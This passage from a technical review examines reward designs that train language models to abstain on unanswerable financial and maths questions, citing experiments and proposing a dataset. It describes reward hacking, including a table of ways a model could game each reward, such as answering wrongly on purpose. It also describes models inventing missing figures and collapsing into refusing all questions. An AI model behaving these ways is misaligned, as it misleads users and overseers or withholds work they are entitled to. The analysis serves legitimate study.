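A system prompt that described the situations in which a model should abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with no significant increase in needless abstention. The single sentence that Song and colleagues added to every problem did not have this effect on their trained models, so developers should probably describe the kinds of gap to look for instead of just allowing the model to say "I don't know".

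These results rely on another language model to label which replies were abstentions, and its labels matched those of human markers 88% of the time. That agreement is high enough to detect large differences between models, but not to rank models a few points apart.

### Finding the gap and answering anyway

A model that answers an unanswerable question may not have noticed that it was unanswerable, or may have noticed and answered anyway. The second failure should be easier to fix, and reasoning models show signs of it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning expressed uncertainty more often than their final answers did.

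Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this more closely with five reasoning models and unanswerable problems from the set that Song and colleagues built. Their prompt told the models not to add assumptions, and to say "I don't know" and explain why if a problem lacked information. Some models still invented the missing information. In a problem about the price of an appliance, one made up a $9.99 handling charge. Others kept reworking the problem until they ran out of tokens, sometimes after writing that information was missing.

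The researchers interrupted the failed attempts partway through and made the model answer immediately. In more than half of the cases where a model had got stuck, it correctly said "I don't know" at least once when interrupted. The share was lower for cases where the model had invented an answer, but rose with model size. When asked at the same points to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason.

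That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the request states that the problem is unanswerable, and finding a gap after being told it exists is much easier than noticing it unprompted.

A second test avoided leading questions. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether the problem had an answer. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models. The activations therefore contain information about whether the problem is answerable. It is less clear that the model can use this information to guide its reply, since the classifier may only be picking up doubts already written in the reasoning.

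The strongest evidence is that Liu, Liu and colleagues were able to use this information. They built a monitor that reads the model's activations as it reasons and steers the model towards abstaining when the activations suggest that the problem is unanswerable. They did not have to retrain the model.

| Model | Unanswerable, declined: alone | With the monitor | Answerable, solved: alone | With the monitor |
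|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The gains are large and the accuracy losses are small. If these problems were faulty as often as the rewritten ones Song and colleagues reviewed, a perfect model would have declined only about 87% of them, so the best results may be closer to the maximum than they look. But the monitor needs access to the model's activations, so a developer who uses a model through a commercial service can't add one.

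When these models abstained without help, they gave the right reason about nine times in ten. Even Fin-R1 did so only about half the time in *RealFin*. The format probably explains much of the difference, because a model can pick "none of the above" without identifying what is wrong with the question, but when it writes "I don't know" in place of a solution, it has usually found a problem.

A reward that checks only the final answer would do nothing to close the gap between noticing and answering, because a model that remarks on a missing condition, assumes a value and matches the gold number still earns the full reward. These results don't show that a reward caused the gap, since the researchers didn't compare the models before and after reinforcement learning.

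### Fin-R1 as a counterexample

*RealFin*'s results suggest that a numeric-answer reward doesn't stop models from noticing missing inputs. Fin-R1, which was trained with such a reward, was the best at naming the missing premise among the eight open models whose explanations were checked. It did so on 42.5% of the English questions and 41.1% of the Chinese ones. The next best model on the Chinese questions reached 18.9%. DianJin-R1, the runner-up in English, was also trained with GRPO to match stored answers, though some of its results in this benchmark look unreliable.

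*RealFin* explains the result by saying that Fin-R1 was designed to check conditions before choosing an answer, but Fin-R1's own paper doesn't support this. It describes a filter that scored worked answers on seven criteria, including logical consistency, relevance and having at least three steps. None of the criteria was whether the question supplies enough information. The format reward requires reasoning before the answer, so the model can check its inputs there, but the reward is the same whether or not it does. The accuracy reward depends only on the answer.

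Other explanations are more plausible. Fin-R1 may have picked up the habit from DeepSeek-R1's worked answers, or its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, may already have had it. Training on thousands of financial calculations may also have taught it which inputs each formula needs, which would make a missing one easier to name. In that case, the reward could have helped it spot missing inputs while making it more inclined to answer anyway.

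Fin-R1 shows a hint of this. *RealFin* reports that the model often identifies the missing condition correctly, then continues for another 200 to 300 tokens, exploring scenarios that the question never suggested. The stuck models in the mathematics study did something similar. In a multiple-choice test, Fin-R1 can still pick "none of the above" after exploring these scenarios, but a user who asks for a margin may get an answer based on whichever scenario it explored last.

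To find out what the reward did, somebody would have to compare Fin-R1 with itself before the GRPO stage. *RealFin* tested neither that version nor Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues had all the necessary versions and compared them on accuracy alone:

| Version | FinQA | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.0 | 65.6 |
| GRPO only | 62.1 | 67.8 |
| Imitation only | 73.0 | 71.9 |
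| Imitation, then GRPO (Fin-R1) | 76.0 | 75.2 |

After the imitation stage, the reward raised Fin-R1's average score by 3.3 points. The model could then name 42.5% of missing premises, but that share may have risen, fallen or stayed the same during the reward stage. The 42.5% result is therefore evidence that a model trained this way can still notice missing information, but not that the reward is harmless.

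### From mathematics to company accounts

Fin-R1 was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model whose refusals fell from 30% to 8% in the mathematics experiment. In both cases, wrong answers and abstentions earned the same reward, and right answers earned more. Neither FinQA nor the competition problems included questions whose correct answer is "cannot be determined". Training this model on FinQA with a numeric-answer reward would therefore probably make it more likely to invent a missing figure.

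But Fin-R1's training differed in ways that could reduce the effect. The imitation stage came first and accounted for most of the improvement on FinQA, so GRPO may have changed the model less than PPO changed the models in the mathematics experiment. The financial data also included text classification and general knowledge, which are less likely to teach a model to calculate no matter what. GRPO has a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, but PPO had a similar one in the mathematics experiment and refusals still collapsed.

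Financial questions also differ from competition problems because they come with a table, where the model has to find its inputs before calculating. Practice at finding the right row might help the model detect when that row is missing. It might equally train the model to act as if the right row is always there and use the nearest substitute, such as the company's operating expenses when the question is about one segment. The mathematics results don't show which effect to expect.

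The closest financial evidence is the poor grounding of the distilled reasoning models in FailSafeQA. Like the 24% decline, this evidence is indirect, because those models learned from examples instead of a reward. Given this and the mathematics experiment, numeric-answer rewards are more likely than not to cause harm in finance, but the evidence is little help in estimating how much.

For underspecified questions, the argument depends almost entirely on the arithmetic. The mathematics experiment included problems with vague conditions, but its models could only solve them or say "I don't know", not ask what the user meant or give a labelled answer for each reading. AbstentionBench counts a clarifying question as an abstention, so its results may include some loss of willingness to ask, but the average doesn't show how much. The −1.29 for asking about the operating margin is correct for that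 group of answers under GRPO, but it is still a prediction that a model trained on thousands of such groups would stop asking real users.

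## Designing rewards that pay for abstaining

The simplest way to stop scoring abstentions the same as wrong answers is to score wrong answers lower. A ternary reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is a penalty the developer chooses.

### When answering pays

Suppose a model has a chance *q* of getting a question right. Answering then has an expected reward of *q* − (1 − *q*)λ, which is the same as (1 + λ)*q* − λ. Abstaining pays 0, so answering is better when

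*q* > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With λ = 4, the cutoff is 80%, so a model with a 75% chance of being right should abstain, because answering would score 0.75 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 on average. With λ = 0, the cutoff is zero and any guess is worth making.

The penalty changes the advantages that GRPO gives to the three groups of eight answers from the previous section. In each group, one reply gave no number:

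| Question | Numeric-answer reward | Ternary, λ = 1 | Ternary, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth: abstention (3 of 7 numbers right) | −0.77 | +0.13 | +0.68 |
| Interest cover: abstention (no number can be right) | 0 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Operating margin: clarifying question (5 of 7 numbers match) | −1.29 | −0.44 | +0.18 |

Training now correctly favours abstaining on interest cover. But it also favours abstaining on revenue growth, although both inputs are in the table, because the model got only three of its seven attempts right. A ternary reward teaches a model to abstain on questions it tends to get wrong, for whatever reason. That is useful, but it is a different skill from recognising that a table lacks an input. "I don't know" earns 0 on both questions, even though practice at division will raise *q* for revenue growth until answering has a positive expected reward, and practice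 can't supply the missing interest expense.

The threshold also depends on which answers the dataset stores. GPT-5.1-mini's 89% on *RealFin*'s revised English questions is above even the 80% cutoff, so training on the stored answers to those questions would still reward guessing the deleted premise.

### TruthRL and the ternary reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with λ = 1 to train two open models on factual questions, and compared this with training on a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Because GRPO measures each reward relative to its group, the binary reward has the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. With the binary reward, the models soon stopped abstaining almost entirely.

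These percentages are for questions that came with retrieved documents. The averages cover four benchmarks, including CRAG. The last column is the percentage left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CRAG** | | | |
| Before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
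| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average of four** | | | |
| Before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Ternary reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average of four** | | | |
| Before training | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| Binary reward | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| Ternary reward | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

The ternary reward removed far more wrong answers than right ones. Compared with the binary reward, it reduced Llama's correct answers by 7.8 points on average and its wrong answers by 28.9 points. For Qwen, the reductions were 10.3 and 35.5 points. The trade is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about 0.3 times as much harm as a right one does good, which is surely true of company accounts.

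Wei and colleagues' main measure, "truthfulness", is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This equals the average ternary reward, so it was bound to favour the model trained on that reward. The three columns that report results separately are better evidence.

### An abstention reward that follows the success rate

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, argue that a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining does not reflect how hard each question is. Their method estimates difficulty from the group of responses that GRPO has already sampled. If *p* is the share of attempted answers that are right, the reward for abstaining is 1 − 2*p*. This gives +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

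Putting this value directly into the reward raises the group's mean on a hard question, which shrinks the advantage of the few correct answers. When Pan and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell by 0.76 points. TIAR therefore calculates the ternary advantages first and then adds 1 − 2*p* only to the abstentions' advantages. For interest cover, the abstention's advantage rises from +2.65 to +3.65. For operating margin, where five of seven attempts match, the clarifying question's advantage falls from −0.44 to −0.87 if the checker treats it as an abstention.

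With λ = 1, an abstention already has a positive advantage exactly when fewer than half of the attempts are right, which is also when 1 − 2*p* is positive. TIAR therefore strengthens the existing incentive without moving the cutoff from 50%.

TIAR's measured benefit over the ternary reward is small. It had a better abstention score on 17 of 31 datasets, and two equally good methods would produce a split at least that favourable about a third of the time. The results also come from one training run per model, and two of the study's tables report different average accuracies for the ternary baseline, 67.07% and 72.7%. A developer could reasonably start with the plain ternary reward.

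### A penalty that silences the model

Since a wrong number can do a lot of harm in finance, a developer may be tempted to choose a large λ. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show what can happen. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school word problems, all of which have answers. The model began with 70.1% of its answers right, so answering everything breaks even at λ = 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at penalties on both sides of that value:

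| λ | Relative to break-even | Accuracy at which answering pays | Held-out problems declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | one quarter | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.8 times | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 times | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 times | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

At the largest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which it should have answered under the threshold rule. At the small penalties, it still answered most problems where its chance of success was below the cutoff. Training largely shifted the model's willingness to answer across all problems together, and adjusted it only a little for individual problems.

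The model kept answering at 1.25 times break-even because it improved quickly. Its accuracy when answering passed the required 75% within 40 steps, after which answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining. At four times break-even, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, below the required 90%, and the model had stopped attempting problems by about step 80. The study's title refers to this race between improving and ceasing to answer. The exact boundary is uncertain because each penalty was tested with only one or two runs of a small model, but the difference between 3% and 99% is clear.

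### How the learning signal disappears

Once a model has stopped answering, it is hard to train it to start again. If all eight replies in a group are abstentions, every advantage is 0, so the group provides no training signal to answer, even if the model could have answered the question.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse this mathematically. Let *P* be the probability that the model answers, and let *v* be the internal score that determines it, so that a higher *v* means a higher *P*. In the simplest case, training changes *v* at the rate

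*P*(1 − *P*) × [(1 + λ)*q* − λ − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

The first part of the bracket is the expected gain from answering. The last term, with strength β, is the anchor that keeps the model close to its starting score *v*₀. Both are multiplied by *P*(1 − *P*), which falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so the anchor weakens along with the reward signal.

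In this analysis, a collapse into refusing everything needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses on average, which means that average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The questions share the machinery that decides whether to answer, so pressure from hard questions also reaches easy ones.
- Abstaining is something the model does during training.

Suppose half the questions have a 90% chance of a right answer and half have a 20% chance. With λ = 4, answering everything earns an average of −1.25 per question, declining everything earns 0, and answering only the easy half earns 0.25. If a model collapses into declining everything, its reward rises from −1.25 to 0, so the training curve looks like steady improvement even as the model becomes useless. Tracking the share of questions answered would reveal the problem immediately. With λ = 1, answering everything earns +0.10, more than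 declining everything, so the first condition no longer holds.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 500 questions that it answered well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse was just as fast, but the model began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

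They also found that GRPO can cancel the effect of the chosen penalty, λ, because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. When seven of eight replies are abstentions and the other is a wrong number, the wrong number's advantage is −2.65 whether λ is 1 or 4. If the one answer is right instead, its advantage is +2.65. Once answers are rare, the model is therefore in effect training with λ = 1, and its cutoff for answering falls from the intended 80% to 50%. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the spread avoids this, though it doesn't prevent the collapse.

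Their repair is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. With *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

α*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

The squared term gives the highest average reward when the reported confidence *c* equals the true chance of being right. After training, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below the chosen cutoff. The weight α has to be greater than 1. With α = 0 and a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt averages 0.79, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero reported confidence gets 1. With α = 2, which the researchers used, the honest attempt averages 1.39 and the deliberately wrong answer still gets 1.

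With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage (the share of questions it would answer) rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the method still needs testing with confidence stated in words. For company accounts, the reward can teach a model that its interest cover figure is unreliable, but it does not teach the model to say that interest expense is missing.

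### Why ternary rewards worked anyway

TruthRL and TIAR both used λ = 1, where GRPO's distortion of the penalty makes no difference. Che and colleagues add that the training questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them earned a positive reward on average. Llama's results on CRAG with retrieved documents fit this explanation. Before training, it got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong, so its break-even penalty was about 1.12, slightly above the λ of 1.

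It fits less well for Qwen on CRAG without retrieved documents. Qwen began with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong, which puts λ = 1 at about 1.6 times break-even if the training questions were as hard as the test questions. After training, it still answered about a third of the questions and got three-quarters of those right. So a model can lose reward on average at the start without collapsing completely. Qwen may have improved soon enough to avoid collapse, as in the run at 1.25 times break-even, or training may have stopped before the collapse finished. Either way, measuring the model's accuracy before choosing λ takes little effort and removes much of the risk of collapse.

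### Paying the model to name what is missing

All these rewards treat an abstention the same way whatever the question. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) instead labels each training question as answerable or unanswerable and scores the reply according to that label. Every reply in the required format also earns 1 point, which the table leaves out.

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
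|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without correctly naming what is missing | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", correctly naming what is missing | – | 1 |

Abstaining on an answerable question scores below a wrong answer, so a model never gains by giving up on one, however hard it is. But the model isn't told which questions are answerable, so it has to judge how likely each one is to be unanswerable. If it would solve the question half the time when it is answerable, and correctly name the gap 80% of the time when it isn't, abstaining has the higher expected reward once that likelihood exceeds about 64%. This cutoff depends only slightly on difficulty, rising from 56% to 69% as the chance of solving the question rises from 10% to 90%. A model that can never name the gap should abstain only when it is 83% sure the question is unanswerable.

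Liang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They first trained it to imitate about 4,600 worked examples from DeepSeek-V3, then used GRPO on the problems that Song and colleagues had built, with about 30% unanswerable. They also tested versions with one ingredient missing or changed:

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Declined and named what was missing |
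|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No imitation stage | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| No reward for naming the gap | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No penalty for false abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
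| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Abstain-R1 named what was missing more often than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. But it declined one in five answerable questions, and a version trained without unanswerable questions was 10.3 points more accurate. Abstain-R1 gives a larger number of appropriate responses than that version only if more than about 14% of questions are unanswerable. The share for the Korean financial chatbot was at least 6.3%, so a developer would prefer Abstain-R1 only if their share were higher or they strongly wanted to avoid fabricated numbers.

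The model learned to name the gap mostly from the worked examples. Without them, it named the gap 8.5% of the time, even with the reward for doing so. Removing only that reward lowered the score from 55.1% to 50.2%.

The 0.7 also depends on another model's judgement. During training, a 3-billion-parameter verifier checked whether each explanation matched a reference explanation, and OpenAI's o4-mini did this in the final test. DeepSeek-V3 generated both the references and the worked examples, so part of Abstain-R1's score may reflect learning to imitate that model's phrasing. Liang and colleagues also left out questions with ambiguous wording, so their reward does not help with the operating margin question.

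### A proposed financial training set

The design proposed below borrows from tested methods, but the combination is untested and a developer would have to tune the reward values.

It starts with an answerable question and makes several versions of its table. Suppose the invented company's interest expense in FY2025 was 18 and its profit before tax was 63, with a note that interest is the only item between operating income and profit before tax. The question is always "What was interest cover in FY2025?"

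| Version of the table | Stored response |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81 / 18 = 4.5 times |
| Interest cell empty, profit before tax shown | 4.5 times, because 81 − 63 = 18 |
| An unrelated cell empty | 4.5 times |
| Interest and profit before tax both removed | Cannot be determined; interest expense for FY2025 is missing |

Without the two middle versions, a model could learn to decline whenever a cell is empty. The complete version matters too, because a model trained only on tables with gaps would probably learn to find a gap in every table. In a bug-finding experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model only on faulty programs, and within 30 steps the share of correct programs it labelled correct fell from 80% to zero.

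For an underspecified question, the dataset stores every reading that a competent person could intend, with its answer. The operating margin question would have "whole company, 15.0%" and "largest segment, 20.0%". Readings whose answers differ immaterially can share one entry. These are possible starting values for the reward, where *c* is the cost of asking the user:

| Question | Reply | Reward |
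|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct number | 1 |
| | Admits failing to work it out, without claiming a gap | 0 |
| | Wrong number, or claims that an available input is missing | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Names the missing input | 1 |
| | Abstains without naming an input | 0.3 |
| | Names the wrong input | 0 |
| | Gives a number | −1 |
| Underspecified | Gives every stored reading, labelled | 1 |
| | Gives one reading, labelled | 0.5 |
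| | Gives one reading without a label | 0 |
| | Gives a number that fits no reading | −1 |
| Any | Asks the user, then replies | Reward for the final reply, minus *c* |

This separates "I couldn't work it out" from "the input isn't in the table", which a plain ternary reward can't do. Saying that an input is missing is a claim about the table, so it should be penalised when false. With these values, naming the missing input earns a higher expected reward than a vague abstention once the model is about 59% sure that an input is missing, assuming it would name the right one.

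A program can do most of the checking, because the dataset stores the missing input as a measure, an entity and a period, and the model has to name it in the same three fields. A list of accepted synonyms would let "finance costs" match "interest expense". If any of several inputs would complete the calculation, the dataset should store each of them. A model verifier then has to judge only the replies that the program can't match. An accountant should check a sample of the altered tables, since 13% of the rewritten problems in the mathematics experiment were faulty.

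The developer should also check whether the starting model is accurate enough to avoid collapsing into constant abstention. With one version in four unanswerable and the underspecified questions set aside, a model that answers everything earns 0.75(2*a* − 1) − 0.25 on average, where *a* is its accuracy on the answerable ones. A model that always abstains vaguely earns 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075. Answering everything therefore earns more only if *a* is above about 72%. Fin-R1's starting model scored 60.0% on FinQA, and 73.0% after the imitation stage, so imitation should come first. Starting with a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1 for wrong numbers would lower that threshold to about 51%, and the developer could raise the penalty as accuracy improves.

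Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on logic puzzles. When a model trained first under a generous reward, it kept giving the honest verdict at least 67% of the time after they made the reward harsher. When the same model trained under the harsher reward from the start, that rate fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

The test set should contain kinds of gap that don't appear in training. If training removes cells and rows, the test could include a figure for the wrong period (interest for nine months but not the full year), a total that contradicts its parts, and a cost that the company never divides between segments. Real filings are essential for the last kind, which leaves no empty cell, and FAITH's unanswerable financial figures are a ready source. All versions of one table should go in the same split.

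### How a model could game each reward

Every reward gives high scores to some behaviour that isn't useful. The table lists the likely examples. Some appeared in the experiments above, and the others are only possibilities.

| Reward | How a model could game it | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Match the gold number | Always give a number | High accuracy, with a fabrication rate near 100% |
| 1, 0, −λ | Decline everything | Average reward rises towards 0 while the share answered falls |
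| Abstention reward that follows the success rate | Fail more attempts, so that abstaining pays more | Accuracy falls on questions it used to solve |
| Answer plus reported confidence, α too low | Answer wrongly on purpose and report zero confidence | Confidence scores improve while accuracy falls |
| Fixed pay for abstaining | Repeat a stock "I don't know" | Many correct abstentions, few that name the input |
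| Pay for naming the missing input | List every input it can think of | Several inputs per reply, and false claims on complete tables |
| Pairs made by deleting cells | Treat any empty cell as a gap | False abstentions on derivable cases, poor results on new kinds of gap |
| A model as verifier | Learn phrases that the verifier accepts | The verifier's scores rise, but a different judge's or an accountant's don't |
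| Pay for every reading | Print a dozen labelled numbers | Figures per reply rise, including on clear questions |
| Pay for asking | Ask about everything | Questions on items with only one reading |

Several of these have simple countermeasures. The checker can accept only as many missing inputs as the dataset stores, and deduct points for each extra number that isn't a stored reading. Declining everything is harder to diagnose, because a cautious model and a collapsed one both abstain a lot. The forced-answer test that Che and colleagues used distinguishes them. If a model declines a question but nearly always gives the right number when forced to answer, the problem is the reward rather than the model's ability to read accounts.
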